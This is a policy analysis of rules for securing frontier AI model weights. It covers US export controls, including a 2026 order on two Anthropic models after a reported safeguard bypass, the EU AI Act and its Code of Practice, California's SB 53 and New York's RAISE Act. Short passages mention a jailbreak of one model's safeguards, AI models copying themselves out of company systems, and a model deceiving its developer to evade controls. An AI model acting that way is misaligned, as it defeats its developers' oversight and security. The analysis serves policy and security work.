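In June 2026, three months before the accord, the US Commerce Department placed binding export controls on the two newest models from Anthropic, one of the accord's signatories, and Anthropic shut both down worldwide for more than two weeks.

Under US export control law, a company needs a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send certain sensitive items abroad. It may also need one to release controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States. The law treats such a release as a "deemed export" to that person's home country.

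### The 2025 rule on weights

The Biden administration tried to protect model weights with export controls in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, formally titled *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. It mainly limited exports of AI chips, but also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

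A company would need a licence to send a closed model's weights to any other country if training the model took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) gives the same threshold. The threshold would rise as open-weight models improved. A closed model would be exempt if training it took less computing than matching the best open-weight model would. Developers could still publish weights freely, as the White House stressed in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

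Companies based in the United States or 18 listed partners, such as Britain and Japan, could store weights abroad without an individual licence, though not in China or certain other countries. In return, the storage site had to meet security conditions. Among other things, its operator had to:

- follow the US government's strict "FedRAMP High" controls for cloud systems, with an accredited outside assessor attesting to this every year;
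- keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used;
- monitor and limit how fast data could leave through every interface to the weights;
- vet staff who could enter the data centre unescorted, and run an insider threat programme.

If someone could extract the weights through an interface in six months or less, the operator also had to restrict the interface to a narrow, carefully reviewed API. For a one-terabyte model, this requirement covers any interface that can send more than about 63 kilobytes, or roughly a dozen thousand-token replies, per second. Almost any popular chatbot would exceed that rate, so the requirement would have applied to most commercial services.

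These conditions were much more precise than the 2023 commitments and resembled parts of RAND's SL3. They also came with an outside check and penalties. Their main weakness was that they didn't cover weights a company kept in the United States.

The conditions never took effect. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. BIS argued in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have stifled innovation, and promised a replacement. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the control on weights as still in place but unenforced in June 2026.

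### From the letter to the lifting

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Officials then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Reddie reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed on the finding.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

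Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but none had such a broad reach.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American organisations that used Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in their own software also lost access. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers complained that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

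On 26 June, Lutnick let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Quartz (2026) put the group at roughly 100 companies and federal agencies. The new letter cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), but did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which makes sense if officials cared most about who was using the model. They could list the organisations with access to Mythos 5, but not the millions of people who might use Fable 5.

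Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Ten days before the original letter, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, whose section on frontier models did not authorise mandatory approval.

### What Anthropic promised in return

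When Lutnick lifted the order, he cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use of Fable or Mythos (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*).

In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it will give officials early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

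Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique Amazon reported, but the classifier blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

None of the published commitments specifically requires Anthropic to protect its weights better, although a future industry standard might. The commitments have more force than those from 2023 because the department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks them.

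### The disputed facts

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards but disagree about how much danger this created. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks also said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's two statements don't mention being asked to do either.

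Anthropic says the technique only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work. In its tests, several less capable models found the same software flaws. Amazon's researchers also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A security researcher who reviewed the findings also disputed that they showed a jailbreak. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* quotes her as saying Amazon's team had asked "questions normal defenders would ask AI".

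Anthropic's evidence is more specific than anything the government has published, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Its first statement also mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, not the exploit code. Most likely, the bypass was real but gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. The new classifier doesn't settle the question, since Anthropic had strong reason to satisfy officials even if it thought they were wrong.

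A second possible motive is much less certain. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a report that officials were partly worried that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil or reverse-engineer it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. Lutnick's letter did cite a rule about foreign military intelligence, but this only weakly supports the report, because he had to allege that kind of risk to use the rule.

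The choice of company is also contentious. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the order. None of this proves that officials acted out of hostility toward the company, but a published standard would have made that suspicion easier to dismiss.

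### Is the export the weights, the answer or the capability?

Weights fit export law best because they are a file that someone can send abroad. API customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected Anthropic's foreign employees but not its ordinary customers. Rozenshtein points out that it could have excluded researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the safeguards.

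The export could instead be the model's answer. The law defines "technology" to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so working attack code might qualify, but most answers contain no such information. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the letter did not identify any controlled item that the models would help someone make or use.

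The department could cover every foreign user only by treating access to the model's capability as an export, which is the weakest of the three readings. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had advised that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. The bill would hardly have been needed if BIS already had that power.

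The department might argue that access amounts to a release because a rival can distil the model. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, responds that the rule on deemed exports excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. Distillation seems even further from a release, because the rival never gets the original weights.

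The order's scope is also hard to justify. The military intelligence rule covers particular countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to foreigners from all countries. His other legal basis allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked whether he had followed the consultation process they believed the law required. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

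The best defence of the order is that officials had to act before they could be sure. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) describes a sweeping suspension as the cautious choice if a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, since officials can judge the technical merits later. This is a good argument for a short emergency power, but it doesn't show that export law already provides one.

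Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The case could have led a court to clarify the law, but Lutnick lifted the order a week later. The law may now stay unclear until the government issues a similar order.

### Two tests for restricting a model

Hoefer distinguishes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. An incremental-risk test measures how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do. A capability test checks only whether the model has a dangerous ability, regardless of whether other models have it too.

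The best argument for the incremental-risk test is that restricting one source of a widely available ability hurts the company and its customers but barely slows an attacker. Anthropic relied on this argument, and said that applying the government's standard to everyone would stop almost all new frontier models. Its best evidence was that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the US government cannot switch off, could reproduce the exploit. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is weaker because the government could restrict that model too.

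The diffusion rule included a version of this test, because its threshold rose with the best published model. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks starts with the same idea, measuring how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. The remaining criteria are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

The strongest argument for the capability test is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and it may spread before officials can prove that a model adds something new. The test is also easier to apply than an incremental test, because officials don't need to know what every other model can do. An incremental test can also miss gradual change. If each of ten models is 10% more capable than the last, every step looks small, but the tenth is about 2.6 times as capable as the model they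 started from.

The right test probably depends on whether the government is restricting access or protecting weights. A company can cut off API access within hours if a model proves more dangerous than expected, so officials usually have time to ask what the model adds to existing capabilities. A company can't get stolen weights back, which is a reason to protect them as soon as a dangerous ability appears, before anyone has measured exactly how new it is. The June order instead cut off access on contested evidence and did not require better protection for the weights.

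Officials could also have used the incremental-risk test to treat the two versions differently. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model. That justifies strict limits on who can use it, which Anthropic had already imposed. For Fable 5, the question was whether the bypass unlocked those unique abilities, and no published evidence shows that it did.

### A command without a standard

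| | 2025 diffusion rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Weights of advanced closed models | Foreign nationals' access to two models |
| Customers abroad | Could use models through an API | Lost access |
| Foreign staff of US companies | Exempt if permanent employees | Included, with some exempted for Mythos 5 on 26 June and the rest on 30 June |
| Security duties | Detailed, for weights stored abroad | None |
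| Notice | Published four months before companies had to comply | Private letter, effective at once |
| Outcome | Withdrawn before companies had to comply | Lifted after 18 days |

The order had the immediate force that voluntary commitments lack. Anthropic disagreed with it in public but obeyed within hours.

Other developers could learn very little from the order about how to avoid the same treatment. Lutnick did not specify which abilities were too dangerous, how well safeguards had to work or what a company had to do to get a licence. CAISI already tests frontier models, but as Hoefer points out, no published standard links test results to specific restrictions. The order may also make companies more reluctant to report flaws in each other's models if a report could lead the government to shut down a product they use or have invested in.

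Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. As a quicker improvement, Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish the technical features that make a model subject to control. Developers would then know when to expect restrictions on who may use their models. This would do little for weight security unless BIS also revived something like the 2025 storage conditions, and even those would not cover weights stored in the United States.

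## Security duties in European, Californian and New York law

The June 2026 export order restricted two models but gave other developers no rule to follow. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that set rules for securing model weights. The EU requires "adequate" security and lets a regulator judge whether a company has it. California and New York let each company choose its level of security but require it to publish its practices and follow them.

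### Article 55 and the models it covers

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those "with systemic risk". These models could cause large-scale harm because their abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Article 55 of the Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*) requires providers to reduce the risks, report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

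The AI Act's term "adequate" is no more precise than the "appropriately secure environment" of the 2023 White House commitments, but under the Act the company does not make the final decision on what the term means.

The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. California and New York set their thresholds at ten times that number. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's guidance on these duties assumed that only five to 15 companies would have to follow them. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the EU threshold within a few years. They wanted the European Commission to update the threshold and give companies a quick way to contest the presumption.

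It is less clear when the duty starts, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

Yet the European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, calls for protection "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle". A model a company is training for sale in Europe therefore probably needs adequate security before release. A model the company keeps for its own research might never fall under the Act, which could exclude models like Anthropic's unreleased Model 2.

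### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it for the first year. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, examine a model, order a company to fix a problem and have a model taken off the European market. Taking a model off the market would hurt the company but would not affect a stolen copy.

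The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so a theft alone doesn't justify a fine.

The EU's powers over general-purpose models began on schedule, but it has delayed other parts of the AI Act. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, will now start in December 2027 or August 2028.

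The AI Office first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests for information. One set covered the safety and security of models, including how companies guard them against physical, human and AI-related risks. The Commission did not name the recipients, but its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

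These requests improve on the voluntary commitments because a company can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model. No fine or finding about weight security appears to be public so far.

The office may struggle to check the answers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. The experts who led the drafting had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the office can draw on a panel of 60 independent scientists and has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may be more useful than the scientists for weight security, because an employee can see an untracked copy of the weights that no outside test of the model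 would reveal.

The Commission also faces political pressure. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump threatened that it would pay "a very big price". *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use its powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, had complained that the EU learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

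### What the Code of Practice requires

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives the EU's guidance on what "adequate" means. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk. Each company that signs must set a Security Goal, which names the attackers its protections should stop.

The company's goal must include protection against outside attackers roughly equal to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. RAND describes the criminal groups that SL3 should stop in almost exactly the same way, but gives the budget in dollars. The goal must also cover insiders, from disgruntled employees to senior managers, and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems.

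The insider requirement is stricter than Anthropic's voluntary ASL-3 standard, which has excluded insiders with access to weights since May 2025. Anthropic has signed the Code, so its European obligations cover these insiders.

The Code doesn't name states, but a company's security goal must include "other expected threat actors" and account for what its models can do. Anthropic considers its Mythos models capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, so it could hardly leave states out of its goal. The AI Office would then have to decide whether security can be adequate when no company can yet meet such a goal.

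The Code also lists specific protections, including these:

| Aim | Measure |
|---|---|
| Account for every copy | A secure register of all devices and locations that store weights |
| Stop unauthorised copying | Access controls, with alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device |
| Protect weights in storage and transit | Encryption with at least 256-bit security |
| Protect weights in use | Confidential computing, where appropriate |
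| Limit access | Reviewed interfaces, limits on output, and few people who can get around them |
| Reduce insider threats | Background checks and periodic tests of employees' integrity |
| Find weaknesses | Frequent red-teaming, and outside security reviews if the company lacks the expertise |

A company may replace a listed measure with an alternative that achieves the same aim, and may phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable. Most of the list resembles RAND's SL3, though RAND doesn't recommend integrity tests until SL4. The outside review is probably the weakest item, because a company can skip it if it judges its own experts good enough.

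By the time a signatory puts a model on the market, it normally has to give the AI Office a report that states its Security Goal, describes its protections and explains how they meet the goal. It can redact this report only where national security law requires it. The public gets at most a summary. The office can therefore check details that Wang and colleagues could not see when they scored the 2023 commitments.

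### When an open model ends the duty

A model is exempt from the Code's security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption is sensible because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

If Sebastian Raschka's estimate of a three-month gap between open and closed models holds, a closed model could become exempt and lose the Code's protection only a few months after release, because a developer in China or elsewhere published a better open model.

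The Code doesn't explain how to compare two models with different strengths. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag further behind closed ones in hacking than in general capabilities, so a closed model might score below an open one on general benchmarks but still be better at breaking into networks. A company could claim the exemption based on the overall score. The better reading is that the model still needs protection, because the Code is meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so a company that relied on a doubtful comparison could still be fined.

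### How a voluntary code gains legal force

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign at all.

Meta still has to obey Article 55. Companies can rely on an approved code to demonstrate compliance with the article, while a company that hasn't signed the Code has to show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply. Signing therefore saves a company from devising its own proof and gives the regulator a list to check.

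A company that follows the Code could still be fined, because adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, according to Samwald and colleagues. The Commission would not fine a signatory simply for breaking the Code, and would have to show that the company had broken the Act. But a signatory without a register of the copies of its model weights would struggle to explain why its security was adequate, because it had already accepted that adequate security includes such a register.

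### California's duty to follow one's own framework

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

Under SB 53, these companies must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including cybersecurity to protect "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security or specify any attackers the company must stop.

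A company may redact details to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets. It must then describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. No agency automatically receives that version.

The most important difference between SB 53 and a voluntary policy is that companies must follow the framework they publish. If a company publishes a rule that two people must approve access to weights and then ignores it, California's attorney general can sue. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk or complies with its framework, except reasonable statements made in good faith. This ban would be easier to use than the federal law on deception, because the state wouldn't have to show that the statement affected customers. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation.

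Under SB 53, a company can still weaken its framework without anyone's approval, but it has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could have made its May 2025 change on insiders under this law, since it published its reasons.

### Theft without injury in California

California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. Theft of model weights counts as such an incident only if it has led to death or bodily injury.

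The law sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours for critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The theft of a dangerous model counts as a critical safety incident only if it has already hurt someone, so the deadline does not apply before then, even if the danger is imminent.

Under SB 53, the theft of model weights might be easier to report if the model itself takes them than if a person does. The law's definition of a reportable incident separately covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, even if no one is hurt, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

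SB 53's chapter on whistleblowers uses a broader definition, which also includes thefts that cause property damage or loss. This affects which employees are protected but doesn't change what the company must report. Still, the state might learn of a theft without a report from the company, because an employee responsible for managing these risks could tell the attorney general about it if they reasonably believed that the company had broken its framework.

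### New York's amended law

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections. It also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, with penalties of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced these duties with a framework much like California's, with the same computing and revenue thresholds and almost the same clause on model weights.

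New York requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle weight security, while California requires only that they describe their approach. A sentence promising industry-leading protection might therefore satisfy California but probably not New York. In New York, companies must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having reason to believe that one has occurred. New York defines such incidents as California does, so it also excludes theft that causes no injury.

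New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act and up to $3 million for each later one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives only the $1 million figure, but the statute contains both.

New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the scheme, and large developers will pay for it. The office can write rules and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could plausibly require developers to report every theft of weights, which would close the gap without a new law. A company might challenge such a rule in court, arguing that it goes further than the legislature intended.

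### A contractor copies the weights

A hypothetical Californian developer with $10 billion in annual revenue has signed the EU Code. It is training a model partly in New York and plans to sell it in Europe. A contractor who maintains the training software has permission to access the model's weights. He copies them to a drive and disappears.

The security team discovers the theft on Monday 1 March 2027, when the RAISE Act is in force. Nobody has been hurt, but the drive is still missing. The company's published framework requires two people to approve access to weights, but a manager had turned off this rule on one cluster to save time.

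| | Report required for the theft itself? | Deadline and recipient | Possible penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, as a Code signatory | Yes | AI Office, by 6 March | Up to 3% of turnover, or $300 million |
| California | No | If someone is injured: Office of Emergency Services, 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | No | If someone is injured: the new state office, 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
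| 2023 White House commitments | No | None | None |

The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. The company would then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it had dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The Code's definition of weight theft requires an "unauthorised actor". The company would have only a weak argument that the contractor was not one, because he had permission to open the file but not to take it.

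The company has a better argument under the Act itself. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, and the Act's definitions override the Code's. A theft that has not yet caused such harm may not qualify. A signatory would be unwise to rely on this argument after promising to report thefts, but a company that hasn't signed the Code, like Meta, could reasonably make it.

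The Commission could fine the company if it showed that the security was inadequate and that the company had been at least negligent. A manager's decision to turn off a safeguard to save time is good evidence of negligence. The case would be much harder to prove if all the safeguards had been working and the contractor had found a new way around them. Because the company had not yet put the model on the market, the Commission would also have to show that the Act already covered it.

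In California and New York, the company could keep the theft secret from the state and still face a penalty for turning off the approval rule. The attorneys general would first have to find out, perhaps from a whistleblower. Telling customers after the theft that it had followed its framework would be a separate violation. Both states' penalties would be small for a company that earns $1 million about every 53 minutes.

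Suppose someone uses the stolen model six months later to attack a hospital, and patients die. The company then has to report the theft in both California and New York once it discovers the connection or, in New York, has good reason to believe there is one. It may never make the connection, because it can't see what a stolen copy is doing. Even a prompt report would come six months after the police had their best chance of finding the drive.

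Under the 2023 commitments, the company would not have had to report the incident to anyone or pay a penalty. It could argue that it had the robust insider threat programme and limited access to weights that it had promised. The contractor's position would be similar in every case, since prosecutors can charge him with stealing trade secrets, as they did the Google engineer Linwei Ding.

### Who chooses the level of security

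The two state laws give companies a reason to word their security commitments loosely, because they hold a company only to the security promises it makes. A firm claim like xAI's, that it can stop a motivated non-state thief, would give a court something definite to test, so a cautious lawyer would recommend looser wording like Google DeepMind's or Meta's. New York's demand for detail should limit this vagueness, but a company could meet it with a detailed description of weak security.

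Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar objection in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) and preferred the original RAISE Act because it required reasonable protection. Under that rule, a court could have found a company's security too weak even if the company had kept every promise. But a company might have learned what "reasonable" meant only after a theft and a lawsuit.

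A law can set a minimum level of security by naming the attackers a company has to stop, as the EU's Code does, without prescribing how to stop them. Lawmakers have good reasons not to choose the measures themselves, because they know less than the companies about how the systems work and a detailed public list would help attackers plan. These reasons don't justify leaving out a minimum altogether.

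Under all three laws, a company could write frameworks, reports and lists of changes and still leave a copy of its weights on a forgotten server. These documents improve security only if someone checks them against the company's actual systems. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits of companies' compliance from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law requires none. In Europe, the AI Office can ask questions and demand access to models, but it has few people to inspect how companies protect them.

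The published frameworks still have some value without audits. They give employees a written standard to compare with what they see at work, and a reason to speak up when the company falls short. They also make it visible when a company weakens its commitments, whereas Anthropic quietly removed its 2023 commitments from its website.

### Rules that grow old

Thresholds based on computing power are easy to apply but become outdated as companies train models with more computing power. The EU's threshold may soon cover many models that are far from the frontier, which would leave a small team of regulators less time for each one. A threshold can also miss a dangerous model that took less computing power to train, although the Commission can designate such a model individually.

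The Code's description of attackers may become outdated sooner. The UK's test on a hardened network suggests that AI agents let a criminal with €1 million do much more than in 2025, when the experts wrote the Code. A company that designed its defences around what ten people could do in 2025 might comply with the Code's wording but fail to stop the criminals it describes. The requirement to consider other expected attackers should prevent this, if the AI Office insists on it.

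The drafters recommended reviewing the Code regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's definitions each year, but only legislators can adopt them. New York's rule-making office could probably act faster than either, at least on reporting.

### Proposals in Congress

A federal law could replace the state duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of minimal regulation. That order can lead to lawsuits but doesn't repeal any state law.

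The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, wants a civilian testing agency. Such an agency would not by itself make companies protect their weights better, because testing what a model can do doesn't involve examining the servers that hold it.

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Weak security would rarely meet that test before a theft, when better protection could still help. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

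Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. If Congress overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act without replacing their provisions on weights, American companies would no longer have to publish and follow their security practices, though those selling advanced models in Europe would still have to comply with Article 55.
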